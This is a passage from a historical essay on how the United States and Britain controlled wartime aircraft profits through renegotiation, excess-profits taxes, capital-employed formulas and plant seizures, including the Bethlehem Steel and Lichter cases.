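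Aircraft companies were close to the bottom row. According to the Chamber, the stockholders' capital of eleven major manufacturers at the end of 1942 equaled only 8% of the assets for which the companies were responsible. The Chamber concluded that an 8% fall in the value of those assets would wipe out the stockholders' capital. Officials could instead conclude from the same figure that the stockholders had put up very little of the money.

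The Chamber's calculation also included government property that the companies were only looking after. Because their wartime records were poor, the companies feared that officials would hold them responsible for missing or unusable stock. This risk was real, but it differed from an owner's risk of bearing every fall in the property's value. How much profit the companies' risk justified therefore depended on contract terms that neither percentage reflected.

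### How Britain used capital employed

The British tried to quantify some of these judgments. In *Contracts and Finance*, the official history of British war contracts, Ashworth (1953) describes how they moved from judging aircraft profits mainly against cost to judging them against the capital a company used.

From 1936, an agreement applied by the British Air Ministry promised aircraft firms a profit of at least 5% of cost on most contracts. As orders grew much faster than the firms' own capital, this rate became too generous. Under a second agreement in 1939, a firm received 6% on its average yearly business from 1936 to 1938, about 4.5% on any increase the following year, and 3% on anything above that. A firm whose orders had grown from £1 million to £2 million and then to £10 million would earn £345,000, or about 3.5%. These rates were for target-cost contracts, and fixed-price contracts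 allowed two percentage points more. American officials also thought profit rates should fall as volume rose, but they never published a scale.

From September 1941, officials usually started from a profit of 7.5% on capital employed, the value of the assets a firm used in the work. They could add to this for efficiency and risk, and the Ministry of Aircraft Production expected efficient firms with fixed-price contracts to earn between 10% and 15%. Officials usually counted government-owned assets at only an eighth of their value.

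If the $10 million net worth of the company in the last row of the table above is treated as its capital employed, adding an eighth of the government's $40 million plant brings the total to $15 million. A 7.5% return on that total would be about $1.1 million, and a 15% return about $2.3 million. Even at the higher rate, more than half of the company's $5 million profit would be excessive.

Actual profits were well above what officials intended. Ashworth gives the average results for a group of aircraft firms:

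| | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected profit on cost | 4.4% | 3.7% | 3.2% | 2.9% |
| Actual profit on cost | 6.4% | 5.7% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| Expected profit on capital | 12.8% | 14.4% | 12.6% | 14.9% |
| Actual profit on capital | 18.5% | 21.6% | 19.1% | 29.7% |

The basis of the capital figures changed during the war, so comparing expected and actual profit within each year is safer than following the trend across years. The firms typically cut their costs further than officials had allowed for, by about 1.5% of turnover. Because turnover was so large relative to capital, this raised the return on capital by nearly half.

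A firm whose turnover was ten times its capital needed a profit of 1.5% on turnover to earn 15% on capital, so officials could not subtract the expected 1.5% from the price without leaving it no profit. The Public Accounts Committee of the House of Commons thought the profits were too high. Ashworth considered it illogical to use fixed prices to encourage firms to make savings and then object when they did. That is a fair reply, but estimates that were wrong in the same direction four years running could also mean that the firms had learned to negotiate generous estimates.

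Capital was also difficult to measure. Officials valued assets at their original cost less depreciation, even though replacement costs were rising, and usually left out goodwill. A firm that had paid too much for its machinery could therefore receive a larger profit than one that had bought carefully. Businesspeople objected that the basic allowance did not rise with output, so a firm that produced less with the same plant earned a higher rate on its sales. The additions for efficiency were supposed to correct this, but contractors never had a clear account of how officials calculated them.

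Britain did not have an American-style renegotiation law, and the ministries usually left fixed prices on main contracts alone once they had agreed them. They dealt with increased profits partly through a 100% excess-profits tax. But from 1943 they systematically reviewed subcontractors' overall profits and asked some for refunds. The Ministry of Supply generally did not reopen prices if a subcontractor had earned no more than 15% on capital employed. These reviews were quite close to American renegotiation, except that they had a rough numerical threshold and a subcontractor with fixed prices could refuse to pay.

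### Were the decisions arbitrary?

American companies complained that they could not tell what officials would allow. A General Electric vice president named Shreve told a House committee in 1943 that uncertainty disturbed industry most. Shreve did not think a formula was possible, and saw this as a reason not to use renegotiation. Representative Disney told Patterson about a contractor who had asked the Atlanta office for its reasons and was told they were "secret criteria."

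Another witness, who had financed a small partnership of young men, said that the partnership had won practically all its work by competitive bidding and made its profit through efficiency. According to the witness, the officer replied that efficiency should pay for inefficiency. This is one side's account, and it contradicts the departments' published policy, but officials could easily have made efficiency pay for inefficiency without intending to.

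For example, suppose two companies each receive $10 million for the same parts. One spends $7 million making them and the other spends $9 million. If officials let each company keep a profit of 10% of its final receipts, the efficient one keeps about $780,000 and the inefficient one keeps $1 million. The efficient company needs a margin of 12.5% to match that $1 million, and a higher one to gain anything from its lower costs. To reward efficiency, a board therefore had to approve margins that looked high to the public.

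The departments replied that a formula would be worse. A fixed percentage would always favor the higher-cost company in this example, and would ignore who had paid for the plant and who had invented the product. This argument is convincing against the 1940 profit cap but less so against formulas in general, since the British combined a starting rate, a partial allowance for government capital, and some discretion. However, the British system still produced large errors and complaints, and it also required a judgment about efficiency.

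The early results suggest that officials distinguished between companies. Wilson reports that by the end of July 1943 they had reviewed 4,866 cases and found no excessive profits in about 40% of them. In the rest, the excess averaged about 16% of selling prices. Companies kept an average profit of about 6%, which Wilson found ironic because business had fought hard against a 6% limit the year before. The average does not show whether efficient companies kept more than inefficient ones. Finding that out would require comparing companies that made the same product at different costs.

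The Chamber believed that the boards had failed such a test. It complained that car companies had kept reasonable profits on aircraft work, while the aircraft manufacturers that had taught them to do it had not. But its company figures gave profit after tax as a share of sales. The aircraft companies' low prewar earnings exposed more of their income to the excess-profits tax, so these figures cannot show how much of the difference renegotiation caused.

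The cases that went to court did not produce a firmer standard. In *Stein Bros. Mfg. Co. v. Secretary of War*, the War Department found $100,000 of the company's profits for nine months of 1942 excessive. The Tax Court determined the amount for itself "from the evidence and certain factors", much as a board would have. The Supreme Court did not let the three firms in its 1948 case challenge the amounts because they had not gone to the Tax Court in time.

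*Pechtel v. United States*, a 1952 U.S. Tax Court case, shows that profit as a percentage of capital or of sales might reveal little about a small aircraft supplier. In the year to April 1945, the partnership sold $355,064 of work to one customer, Eastern Aircraft, and made a profit of about $175,000 on all its work. One partner, Victor Pechtel, had provided the working capital for the first weeks, and two others each repaid him $15,000 from their share of the profits. Because the partners had invested so little, almost any successful year would have produced a very high return on capital. Their profit on sales was also hard to compare with a corporation's, because the $175,000 did not deduct any salaries for the partners, whereas a corporation would have deducted its executives' pay.

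## What aircraft companies kept after renegotiation and tax

A company that lost part of its profit in renegotiation had usually paid or owed heavy taxes on the same money. The government gave it credit for those taxes, so returning $1 million might cost the company only about $200,000. The excess-profits tax therefore mattered more to a typical aircraft company than the renegotiation boards did.

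### The excess-profits tax

Congress passed the excess-profits tax in October 1940, when it suspended the profit cap. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Excess-Profits Tax Amendments of 1941* (1941), the tax was meant to help pay for rearmament and to keep it from creating new war millionaires. Unlike the cap, which had applied to particular contracts, the tax applied to a company's whole income, civilian as well as military. Its rates were graduated, with an initial top rate of 50%.

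The tax fell only on profit above a normal level, which a company could calculate in two ways. Under the earnings method, the exempt profit was 95% of the company's average income from 1936 to 1939. According to Avi-Yonah (2020), the company could also exempt 8% of any net addition to its capital, but had to subtract 6% of any net reduction. Under the invested-capital method, the exempt profit was a percentage return on the company's capital. The Senate Finance Committee's *The Second Revenue Bill of 1940* (1940) set this return at 8%. Congress later reduced it for larger companies. The Tax Foundation gives a wartime scale of 8% on the first $5 million of capital, falling to 5% on capital above $10 million.

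By 1942 the excess-profits tax rate was a flat 90%. Congress also capped a company's combined income and excess-profits taxes at 80%, and promised to refund 10% of the excess-profits tax after the war. Shoup, in *The Concept of Excess Profits Under the Revenue Acts of 1940-42*, put the resulting rate between 72% and 81%. A company that paid the full 90% and later got a tenth of it back would have paid 81%. A company at the cap would have paid slightly more than 72%, because the refund did not cover its ordinary income tax. Later in the war Congress raised the 90% rate to 95%.

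### Why low pre-war earnings hurt aircraft makers

The aircraft companies had earned little in the late 1930s and had little capital, so neither method exempted much of their wartime profit. A government-owned factory did not count toward the invested capital of the company running it.

The table below compares two hypothetical companies, an established manufacturer and an aircraft company, that each earn $10 million in a war year. The established manufacturer averaged $8 million a year before the war. The aircraft company averaged $300,000 and has $5 million of invested capital, so it chooses the invested-capital method. The example assumes a 40% income tax on the exempt profit and leaves out minor exemptions.

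| | Established manufacturer | Aircraft company |
|---|---|---|
| Profit exempt from the excess-profits tax | $7.60 million | $0.40 million |
| Excess-profits tax at 90% | $2.16 million | $8.64 million |
| Income tax at 40% | $3.04 million | $0.16 million |
| Total before the ceiling | $5.20 million | $8.80 million |
| Total after the 80% ceiling | $5.20 million | $8.00 million |
| Kept, before any post-war refund | $4.80 million | $2.00 million |

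At these rates, a company reached the ceiling when its exempt profit was less than a fifth of its income. Many aircraft companies were probably at or near the ceiling because their business had grown so much.

Congress tried to help companies that had been growing before the war. Shoup describes a formula that took the average income of 1938 and 1939 and added half of its increase over the average for 1936 and 1937, up to the income of the best year. For example, a company that earned $100,000, $200,000, $400,000 and $500,000 in those four years had a simple average of $300,000, but the growth formula gave it $500,000, of which 95% was exempt. Among the 1941 returns that the Treasury had tabulated, more than half of the companies using the earnings method chose this formula. The extra exemption of about $200,000 would have been little help to the company in this example if it was now earning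 $10 million.

From 1942 a company could also ask for relief if its pre-war earnings were unrepresentative. The Treasury would then estimate what the company should have earned. One case Congress had in mind was a distiller founded in 1935, which had little to sell for most of the period because its whisky was still aging. An aircraft company that had spent those years developing a bomber could have made a similar argument. However, the law set no definite standard for making this estimate, so a company could not count on the relief.

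The tax was harsher on aircraft companies than on established manufacturers, partly by design. Shoup thought Congress had kept the exempt return on capital fairly low so that companies whose war boom followed years of stagnation would pay at least some excess-profits tax. Nearly all of an aircraft company's wartime income was due to the war.

The companies had a stronger complaint about how the tax treated other companies. A car manufacturer could stop making cars, earn its whole income from war contracts, and still exempt an amount based on its pre-war profit from cars. Two companies doing the same war work could pay very different taxes because one had been more profitable in 1937.

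### Five-year write-offs

A company that built its own war plant could deduct the cost over five years, as the manufacturers had asked in 1940. The high wartime tax rates made this concession more valuable. Suppose a company spends $5 million on a factory and pays tax at 80% for five years and 40% afterwards:

| | Written off over 20 years | Written off over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Tax saved in the first five years | $1.0 million | $4.0 million |
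| Tax saved later | $1.5 million | none |
| Company's own cost after tax | $2.5 million | $1.0 million |

The company still owns the factory after the war and can use it or sell it.

According to the Senate Finance Committee, officials also counted the yearly write-off as a cost in renegotiation, to the extent that the factory was doing war work. This lowered the profit the board reviewed, so a company that later qualified for a faster write-off might have refunded too much and could claim a rebate. In a later case about a claim by the company Airco, Judge Nichols wrote that Congress had apparently expected the rebate to be simple arithmetic. Airco's claim, however, was complicated by a dispute over its wartime taxes that had gone to the Supreme Court.

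The write-off mattered less to aircraft companies than their 1940 campaign for it might suggest, because the government paid for most of the industry's expansion and a company could not write off a factory it did not own.

### What a refund cost after tax

In October 1942 Congress set the rules for how renegotiation and taxes would work together. Watts, who helped apply the rules as a lawyer for the War Department's price adjustment board, explains them in *Renegotiation and Federal Taxation*. The main principle was that a company should not have to give up the same profit twice.

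Suppose an aircraft company has sales of 100 and a profit of 15, and pays tax at 80%. The board then decides that 5 of the profit is excessive:

| | Before renegotiation | After renegotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Price the government pays | 100 | 95 |
| Profit before tax | 15 | 10 |
| Tax | 12 | 8 |
| Profit the company keeps | 3 | 2 |
| Government's cost after tax receipts | 88 | 87 |

The board announces a recovery of 5, but the government gains only 1 overall because it collects 4 less in tax. The company's profit falls by 13, from 15 to 2, but the tax alone would have taken 12.

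The procedure depended on whether the company had already filed its tax return. If it had, the local tax office calculated how much lower its tax would have been without the excessive profit. The board subtracted this tax credit of 4 from the refund of 5, and the company paid the remaining 1 in cash. If it had not yet filed, it paid the full 5 but left that amount out of its taxable income. The company kept the same profit either way, although the timing of its payments could differ.

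The post-war refund changes the result slightly. If all the tax in the example is excess-profits tax, the company can expect to get back 1.2 without renegotiation but only 0.8 with it. Renegotiation therefore costs the company 1.4 after the refund. Watts pointed out that if the government had not reduced the refund in this way, a company would have received a bonus for overcharging.

Renegotiation recovered much more, after tax, from companies that had not paid the excess-profits tax. If a company had high pre-war earnings and paid only 40% on the profit in question, a refund of 5 would have left the government 3 better off. Renegotiating with an aircraft company near the ceiling raised relatively little money.

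Shoup suggested that officials could bear the responsibility of judging profits only because they knew the Treasury would collect most of whatever profit they let companies keep. Knowing this may have made some boards more lenient, although that is a guess about their motives.

The three firms in the Supreme Court's *Lichter v. United States* (1948), which had refused to pay, show how large the credits were in practice:

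| Firm and period | Excessive profit | Tax credit | Owed in cash | Cash as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander (wool combing), year to June 1942 | $22,500 | $15,021 | $7,479 | 33% |
| Lichter (construction), 1942 | $70,000 | $42,981 | $27,019 | 39% |
| Alexander, year to June 1943 | $45,000 | $36,596 | $8,404 | 19% |
| Pownall (machine parts), 1943 | $628,373 | $514,664 | $113,709 | 18% |

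Alexander's second refund was twice its first, but the firm owed only about $900 more in cash because its tax rate had risen. Lincoln Electric's proportions were similar to those in the last two rows.

### Wartime totals

Smith (1969), in *The United States Renegotiation Board*, gives the final figures from the War Contracts Price Adjustment Board. Officials recovered about $11 billion on some $223 billion of sales subject to renegotiation, or about $4 billion after credit for taxes. The government spent $41 million on administration, about one cent for every dollar it gained after tax, not counting what companies spent on accountants, lawyers and their executives' time.

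The gross recovery was about 4.9% of sales and the net recovery about 1.8%. The difference implies an average tax rate of about 64% on the profits that companies gave up. That rate is well below the 80% in the example, probably because tax rates were lower early in the war and many companies were not at the ceiling.

The $4 billion figure is the better starting point for estimating how much less the war cost taxpayers. The larger figure is a better measure of how far officials thought prices had been too high. It also matters for the War Department's budget, because the department kept all the savings from any cut in future prices, while the Treasury bore the loss of tax.

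*Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* cites an estimate that renegotiation cut the average pre-tax margin of the companies it affected from 18.5% of sales to 10.8%. At an 80% tax rate, their after-tax margin would have fallen from 3.7% to about 2.2%. Owners would have lost about 1.5% of sales, which is small relative to the price but about two-fifths of their after-tax profit.

### The industry's case in 1944

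The Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce of America reported in its 1944 brief that, after taxes and renegotiation, Grumman kept 2.4% of its 1942 sales and United Aircraft, a major maker of engines and propellers, kept 3.3%. General Motors kept 8.3%, Eastman Kodak 10.5% and du Pont 13.8%. The Chamber said aircraft companies had kept the smallest profits of any important industry even though they had designed their own weapons and expanded more than anyone else.

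The Chamber wrote the brief to persuade the officials who were about to renegotiate its members' 1943 profits, and chose comparisons that favored its members. It admitted that the officials could do nothing about the excess-profits tax, and asked them to make allowances in renegotiation instead.

Differences in tax could explain much of the gap between the 2.4% of sales that Grumman kept after tax and the 8.3% that General Motors kept. If Grumman paid 80% of its profit in tax and General Motors paid 50%, their pre-tax margins were 12% and 16.6%. General Motors' margin would then have been only 1.4 times Grumman's before tax, compared with about three and a half times after tax. If Grumman instead paid 70%, which was Bell's average, its pre-tax margin was 8%. The actual tax rates may have been different.

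At an 80% tax rate, an aircraft company would have needed a pre-tax margin of 41.5% to keep the same 8.3% of its sales after tax. A board probably would not have approved that.

The Chamber had stronger evidence that the companies were short of cash. It relied on the Harvard study mentioned earlier, which covered eleven manufacturers that did more than three-quarters of warplane construction. These companies had only $1.09 of current assets for each dollar of current debt. At the end of 1942 the average company owed the government $49.5 million, including taxes and renegotiation refunds, but had $29.3 million in cash and securities.

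A fall of 11.6% in the value of the inventory for which the eleven companies were responsible would have wiped out their working capital, which came to about $12.6 million each. Harvard reported that few if any of the major companies counted their whole inventory at the end of the year, because this would have slowed production, so they could not be sure what they had. Frequent design changes could also make parts obsolete.

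But a company's ratio of current assets to current debts can fall because the company is growing, even if it is earning enough. Suppose a company starts with $29 million of current assets and $17 million of current debts, a ratio of about 1.7. To fill new orders, it buys materials with government advances and credit from suppliers, which adds $116 million to both its current assets and its current debts. Its ratio falls to 1.09, although it has lost no money and its current assets still exceed its current debts by $12 million. The average company in the Harvard study had expanded production twenty-fold in three years, so much of the decline in its ratio would probably have happened even without renegotiation.

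The comparison with cash also left out the money that customers, mainly the government, owed the companies. Those payments would normally help to cover the $49.5 million, but they could arrive late, or officials could dispute them, as officials did at Bell. A company in that position might need faster payment or a loan more than a higher profit.

### Return on capital and survival after the war

The Chamber did not report its members' return on net worth, which can be high for the owners even when the margin on sales is thin. It also did not report how much its members had paid in dividends, and a company that pays out most of its profit will remain short of capital however much it earns.

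The Chamber's own figures allow a rough estimate of the return. The eleven companies were responsible for $2.93 billion of assets at the end of 1942, and the stockholders' share was 8%, so the companies' combined net worth was about $235 million. If they produced three-quarters of the $11 billion of aircraft output in 1943 and kept 2.4% of the value of what they produced after tax and renegotiation, they made about $198 million, or 84% of that net worth. If they kept only 1%, their return was still about 35%.

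This estimate could be much too high, because the output total may include work or equipment that did not count as these companies' own sales, and their 1943 margins may have differed from Grumman's in 1942. But the return would look low only if these errors were very large. The Chamber could reasonably say that its members had thin margins and reserves, but it had not shown that their owners earned low returns.

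The Chamber replied, in effect, that current profits were an illusion because large losses were coming. Companies would have to settle thousands of canceled contracts, pay subcontractors, and keep their plants and staff together while they converted to civilian work. The Chamber also expected them to sell little, because 14,000 transport aircraft would be available by the end of 1944, including at least a five-year supply of the four-engine C-54.

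These were serious risks, and many of them came directly from war production. But companies could recover part of any loss through the tax system. Watts gives the example of a company that earned $3 million in 1942, paid $2.4 million in tax, and then refunded $2 million in renegotiation, with a tax credit of $1.6 million. That left it with $1 million of taxable income, on which it had paid $800,000 in tax. If it lost $1.5 million after the war, it could carry the loss back to 1942 and reclaim up to $800,000.

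Without renegotiation, the same loss would have brought a tax refund of about $1.2 million. Renegotiation therefore cost the company $400,000 in cash at settlement and could later cost it another $400,000 in lost refunds, unless it could use the rest of its loss against another year's income. The Chamber was right that the two burdens interacted, but it did not mention that the Treasury would bear much of the post-war loss.

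Boeing, Douglas, Lockheed, Grumman and United Aircraft all survived demobilization, and by the early 1950s they were supplying jet aircraft or engines to the services. This is good evidence that renegotiation and tax did not ruin the leading companies. It is weaker evidence that their wartime profits were adequate, because tax refunds, cheap access to government plant and new military orders during the Korean War also helped them. Their survival is also a poor guide to how small subcontractors fared, or to the research that a better-financed company might have done in 1946.

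### Effects on output and costs

High taxes had already left companies little reward for cutting costs, and renegotiation reduced it further. Before any post-war refund, a company at the 80% tax ceiling would keep $200,000 of a $1 million saving on a fixed-price contract. If it expected the board to take half of the saving, it would expect to keep $100,000. With renegotiation but no tax, it would have kept $500,000.

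The same rates meant that waste cost owners little. If a company at the ceiling spent $1 million on unnecessary staff and officials accepted the expense, its owners would lose only $200,000, or $100,000 if the board would have taken half of the money anyway. Carter Glass, then Secretary of the Treasury, made this objection to the First World War's excess-profits tax in 1919. Time quotes him as saying that it "encourages wasteful expenditure". Renegotiation could in principle correct for this because officials, unlike tax collectors, were supposed to reject unreasonable costs and reward efficiency. But a company had to guess in advance how much credit it would get for being efficient.

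There is little sign that renegotiation and tax stopped companies from producing. American factories built 47,873 military aircraft in 1942, the year renegotiation began, and 85,946 in 1943. Even some of the law's fiercest opponents kept producing. *Taking a Nickel Out of the Cash Register* cites a November 1942 Newsweek headline, "Hawley Cusses Washington but Turns Out Stuff," about the head of Northern Pump, which had just published its pamphlet against the law.

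Manufacturers refused to sign contracts in 1940 because of the profit cap, but their situation had changed by 1942. The country was at war, civilian production had largely stopped, and they already had factories and workers for military orders. Renegotiation also came after the work was done, so a company could dispute its profit while it kept producing. There was no second contracting dispute, which shows that manufacturers could tolerate renegotiation under those conditions, though they might not have in 1940.

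The increase in output is also poor evidence that renegotiation did no harm. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* attributes the aircraft program's success largely to bold decisions before the war and the factories that resulted in 1940 and 1941. Those factories would have raised output in 1943 under almost any system of payment. Companies might have produced more if they had kept more of the profit, although shortages of materials and trained workers would have limited the difference.

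Costs present the same problem. According to the Chamber, by mid-1943 companies needed 9 workers for every 100 they had needed to build an attack bomber in 1940. They needed 5 for an interceptor and 10 for a medium bomber. Much of this improvement came from longer production runs and better tools, and some of it occurred before April 1942. The Chamber also credited cooperation, as when Consolidated's press for wing ribs broke down and the company sent its dies, materials and a crew to use an idle press at a Douglas plant overnight. Profit on a particular contract does not obviously explain Douglas's help.

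British aircraft firms kept their costs below officials' estimates even under a 100% excess-profits tax. Unless the estimates were too high, this suggests companies will look for savings even when they can keep very little of the money. They may do so because they care about later orders or their reputation, or because engineers like solving production problems.

The wartime totals cannot separate the effects of renegotiation from those of taxes, learning, new factories and patriotism, because all of these changed at about the same time. A better test would compare similar plants making the same aircraft, some that expected renegotiation and some that were exempt. Periodic repricing created some such exemptions, but officials gave them to large contracts with good cost records, and those companies might have done better anyway.

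The officials who ran renegotiation believed that it had lowered prices well beyond the refunds. Smith reports the board's claims that companies quoted prices closer to their expected costs because they anticipated a review, and that some made voluntary refunds and price cuts. The board was judging its own work, and it conceded that it could not measure these voluntary reductions directly. But the claim about quoted prices is plausible, because a company had less to gain from a high price if officials were likely to take back much of the profit.

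The effect of renegotiation on incentives also depends on what the government would have used instead. The Supreme Court wrote in 1948 that experience with the alternatives had convinced the government that a fixed initial price was still the best incentive to production. In 1942, officials could hardly have defended fixed prices without a way to recover the profit when an estimate turned out to be far too high. They would probably have used more cost-plus-fixed-fee contracts, which gave companies less reason to control their costs than even a renegotiated fixed price did.

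Congress was still concerned about this in 1951, when it considered a new renegotiation law. The Senate Finance Committee's *Renegotiation Act of 1951* (1951) found it unclear whether the House bill gave companies enough reason to reduce their costs, and proposed requiring officials to give favorable recognition to efficiency.

Companies' costs on the $223 billion of sales were probably around $200 billion. If renegotiation raised those costs by only 2%, the increase would have canceled the $4 billion that the government gained after tax. If it instead led companies to quote prices 2% lower, the gain would have roughly doubled, before counting any change in tax receipts. Neither effect would be visible in the production records, because the labor needed to build each aircraft was falling by much more than 2%.

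## Compulsory powers and the constitutional limits on recovering profits

Most companies settled with the renegotiation boards, and nearly all of them had signed their war contracts without being formally ordered to. But Congress had given officials the power to make a company produce and to take over its factory if it refused. Companies knew this when they negotiated, and courts repeatedly referred to it when deciding how much profit a contractor could keep.

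### Orders, requisition and seizure

The Selective Training and Service Act introduced the draft in September 1940 (U.S. Congress, 1940). Section 9 let the President, through the War or Navy Department, order any company to supply a product that it usually made or could make, even if it had no previous government business. The company had to put the order ahead of all its other work, including contracts it had already signed.

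The Secretary of War or of the Navy decided what price was reasonable. If a company refused the order or the price, the President could take immediate possession of its plant and have the Army or Navy run it. This applied to plants that made military supplies and to plants that could readily convert to making them. Refusal was also a felony, punishable by up to three years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000.

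Congress required "fair and just" compensation for goods supplied under an order and "fair and just" rent for a seized plant, so a company that thought the Secretary's price too low had grounds to sue for more. The government could also requisition property, such as a stock of metal or a finished engine, but the Fifth Amendment required it to pay the owner just compensation. Requisition did little to expand aircraft production, because most of the aircraft that officials wanted had not yet been built.

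In the First World War, officials often issued compulsory orders when a quoted price looked too high, and companies attached no stigma to receiving one. Hensel and McClung wrote during the Second World War that officials by then rarely used such orders. Seizures were more common, but usually resulted from labor disputes. WestExec, a consulting firm, counts more than four dozen seizures during labor disputes in that war, mostly of companies that made war materials.

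### Inglewood, Brewster and Lord Manufacturing

Neither of the two best-known takeovers of aircraft plants was over the price of aircraft. On June 9, 1941, *Executive Order 8773* (Roosevelt, 1941) directed the Secretary of War to take over North American Aviation's plant at Inglewood, California, where workers were on strike. *Strike Broken* (Papers Past), a newspaper report from that day, says that 2,000 pickets had kept 1,000 men from returning to work and had thrown tear-gas bombs back at the police. *This Day in Labor History* (Lawyers, Guns & Money, 2025) notes that the national union leadership supported the use of troops against its own strikers.

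According to *FDR Forced to Send in Military During 1941 North American Aviation Strike*, the Army left a few weeks later, after the workers approved a contract with the raises they had demanded. The dispute was therefore about wages, and the takeover did not hold down the cost of the company's aircraft.

The Navy seized Brewster Aeronautical's plants in New York, New Jersey and Pennsylvania in April 1942. Time reported that Brewster was the fifth American company the government had seized since the war began in Europe, and that the other four seizures had all come during labor disputes. Brewster's problems were poor management and late deliveries. According to Time, its new assembly plant at Johnsville was supposed to be turning out finished planes rapidly.

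A smaller company did lose its plant over price. In September 1944 the Secretaries of War and the Navy used the new repricing law to set prices for Lord Manufacturing, of Erie, Pennsylvania, which made aircraft parts and other war materials. A month later, in *Executive Order 9493*, Roosevelt (1944) found that the company had changed its terms of sale to get more than the set prices and had willfully refused to deliver at those prices. He ordered the Navy to take over the plant and let it hire the company's employees, use the company's contractual rights, and stay until the Navy was satisfied that the plant would run in a way that served the war effort.

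In *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Collisson* (Gibson, 1945), Lord asked a judge to stop an official from seizing property that the government had not yet taken. The company also contested the renegotiation of its profits for 1942, 1943 and 1944. According to *Lord Mfg. Co. v. Stimson* (Prettyman, 1947), the government planned to collect its claims for 1942 and 1943 by withholding money it owed the company. Withholding was much easier than seizing a factory, and most contractors had more reason to worry about it.

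### How voluntary the agreements were

Officials rarely used compulsion to set prices, which could mean that the threat was unimportant or that it worked so well they seldom had to carry it out. The best evidence for the second explanation comes from Bernard Baruch, who ran the War Industries Board in the First World War. No statute gave the board a general power to fix prices, so it relied on the President's power to issue compulsory orders and on its own control over who got scarce materials. It announced its prices as agreements with each industry.

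In a 1921 report to the President, Baruch emphasized the negotiations. A decade later, he admitted to the War Policies Commission, a federal inquiry, that the board could not have gotten everyone to comply without the possibility of compulsion. Hensel and McClung report that Baruch called "price-fixing by agreement" as much of a euphemism as calling conscription "selective service". The board's lawyers had concluded in June 1918 that threatening to commandeer a company's property to get its agreement on a price was not legally duress.

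This is strong evidence because Baruch was correcting an account that had flattered the board. But the board dealt almost entirely with raw materials, whose producers were easier to compare and replace than aircraft designers. And although the threat got companies to agree to prices, the board set those prices fairly high to keep the least efficient producers in business, so the efficient ones made large profits.

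An example shows why the threat could be weaker against an aircraft company. Suppose a company asks $120,000 for an aircraft and the Secretary thinks $100,000 is reasonable. If the company obeys a compulsory order and sues, it expects a court to award it $108,000 in total, less $3,000 in legal costs, so it should accept any offer above $105,000. But suppose the company would refuse the order, and running its factory without its managers' full cooperation would cost the government another $20,000 per aircraft in delays and mistakes. Compulsion would then cost the government $128,000, so it would be better off paying the $120,000. The threat would work only if the company believed that officials would seize the factory anyway and its managers feared prison.

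Events in 1940 suggest that compulsion was not enough. Congress passed section 9 on September 16, a week after it removed aircraft from the 8% profit limit and three weeks before it suspended the whole cap. Legislators who thought they could simply order companies to build bombers would have had less reason to make these concessions. The threat was probably more credible by 1944, when the Navy took over Lord's plant, because officials had by then seized dozens of plants and kept detailed records of what production should cost.

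### *United States v. Bethlehem Steel* (1942)

The U.S. Supreme Court considered the same question in the dispute over Bethlehem's shipbuilding profits from the First World War. The government argued that it had been the one under duress, because it had needed ships immediately and Bethlehem, the world's largest shipbuilder, had insisted on its terms.

Because Bethlehem kept half of any savings below the estimated cost, the estimate in each of its 13 contracts largely determined its profit. For a typical tanker, the estimate was $1,865,000 and the fixed fee was $185,000, or about 10%. On average, Bethlehem's costs before extra work were about 22% below the estimates. At that rate, the tanker would have cost about $1,448,000, and Bethlehem would have earned another $208,000 as its half of the savings, for a total profit of 27% of cost.

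The government did not bargain very hard over this estimate. Harry Brown, Bethlehem's technical manager, took the cost of a recently finished tanker, assumed that wages and material costs would rise steeply and that workers would become 30% less efficient, and added 10% for contingencies. This came to $1,863,000. Joseph Powell, a vice president, then added more, and later testified that he did so partly to leave room for bargaining. The government's negotiators complained that the figure was too high but never asked how Bethlehem had reached it. They got it reduced to almost exactly Brown's original figure.

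Justice Hugo Black, writing for the majority, upheld the contracts. The government had dropped its claim of fraud by then. Black rejected the claim of duress because the 1917 shipping law had let officials take over Bethlehem's shipyards, or order ships at a price set by the President and leave Bethlehem to sue if it wanted more. The officials had never suggested a takeover to Bethlehem. The official with final authority wanted high estimates, on the theory that a contractor with a low estimate would "lose interest in keeping the cost down". Another negotiator cared more about speed because a tax on war profits was coming.

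Black also compared Bethlehem's 22% profit with other companies' wartime profits. Salmon canneries, which sold much of their output to the government, averaged profits of 52% of cost in 1917. One of the two main sulfur producers sold its product for more than three times its cost. Bethlehem's profit was ordinary by the standards of the First World War, when high profits were common.

The Court ruled this way mainly because Congress had authorized the purchase of ships through ordinary business bargaining, knowing that shipyards would be overloaded and would expect a profit. The Court would not change the result more than twenty years later just because it found the profits offensive. Black wrote that Congress could instead deal with war profits by fixing prices, capping profits, taxing them, reserving the right to cancel contracts, requisitioning factories, or building its own. If these measures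 were not enough, the Constitution gave Congress, not the Court, the power to pass new laws.

Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that courts should refuse to help one side exploit the other's desperate need. He considered the power to take over the shipyards "an empty weapon", because the government needed Bethlehem's organization and could not force people to work well. Bethlehem itself had admitted that the government really needed the company's knowledge of how to build ships. Frankfurter also objected to measuring the profit against cost, since the government had advanced the money for the work and Bethlehem had taken no risk of loss.

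Frankfurter's account of the bargaining is better than Black's, and it also applies to the companies that designed aircraft. But Bethlehem had written to the head of the shipbuilding program, offering to build the ships on whatever terms he chose. Frankfurter replied that the government's active negotiators never knew about the letter. Even so, the letter makes it harder to believe that Bethlehem would have refused to cooperate. Black's rule is also more practical, because if a contractor's bargaining power were enough to cancel a contract, almost any wartime agreement could be cancelled.

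Black's opinion included an important argument for the government. He wrote that since Congress could draft men, its power to "draft business organizations to support the fighting men" could be no less. Congress created renegotiation ten weeks later, and the government relied on this argument for the next six years.

### *Lichter v. United States* (1948)

Three small subcontractors brought the constitutional challenge: the Lichters, who did construction work; the Pownalls, who made machine parts; and the Alexander company, which combed wool. The lower courts had ruled unanimously for the government. The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that the Renegotiation Act was constitutional on its face, in an opinion by Justice Harold Burton that dealt with five main issues.

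**War powers.** The Constitution lets Congress raise and support armies and pass the laws "necessary and proper" for doing so. Burton reasoned that drafting a man interferes with liberty much more than taking part of a manufacturer's profit, and that the manufacturer had a far better assurance of a reasonable return than a soldier did. If the Constitution allows the draft, it must allow renegotiation. Burton added that Congress could have put all war industry under government control, and had chosen renegotiation in order to avoid a "totalitarian model". (The opinion gave the atomic bomb as an example of an industry that the government owned and operated exclusively, although du Pont and other private companies ran several of the main plants.)

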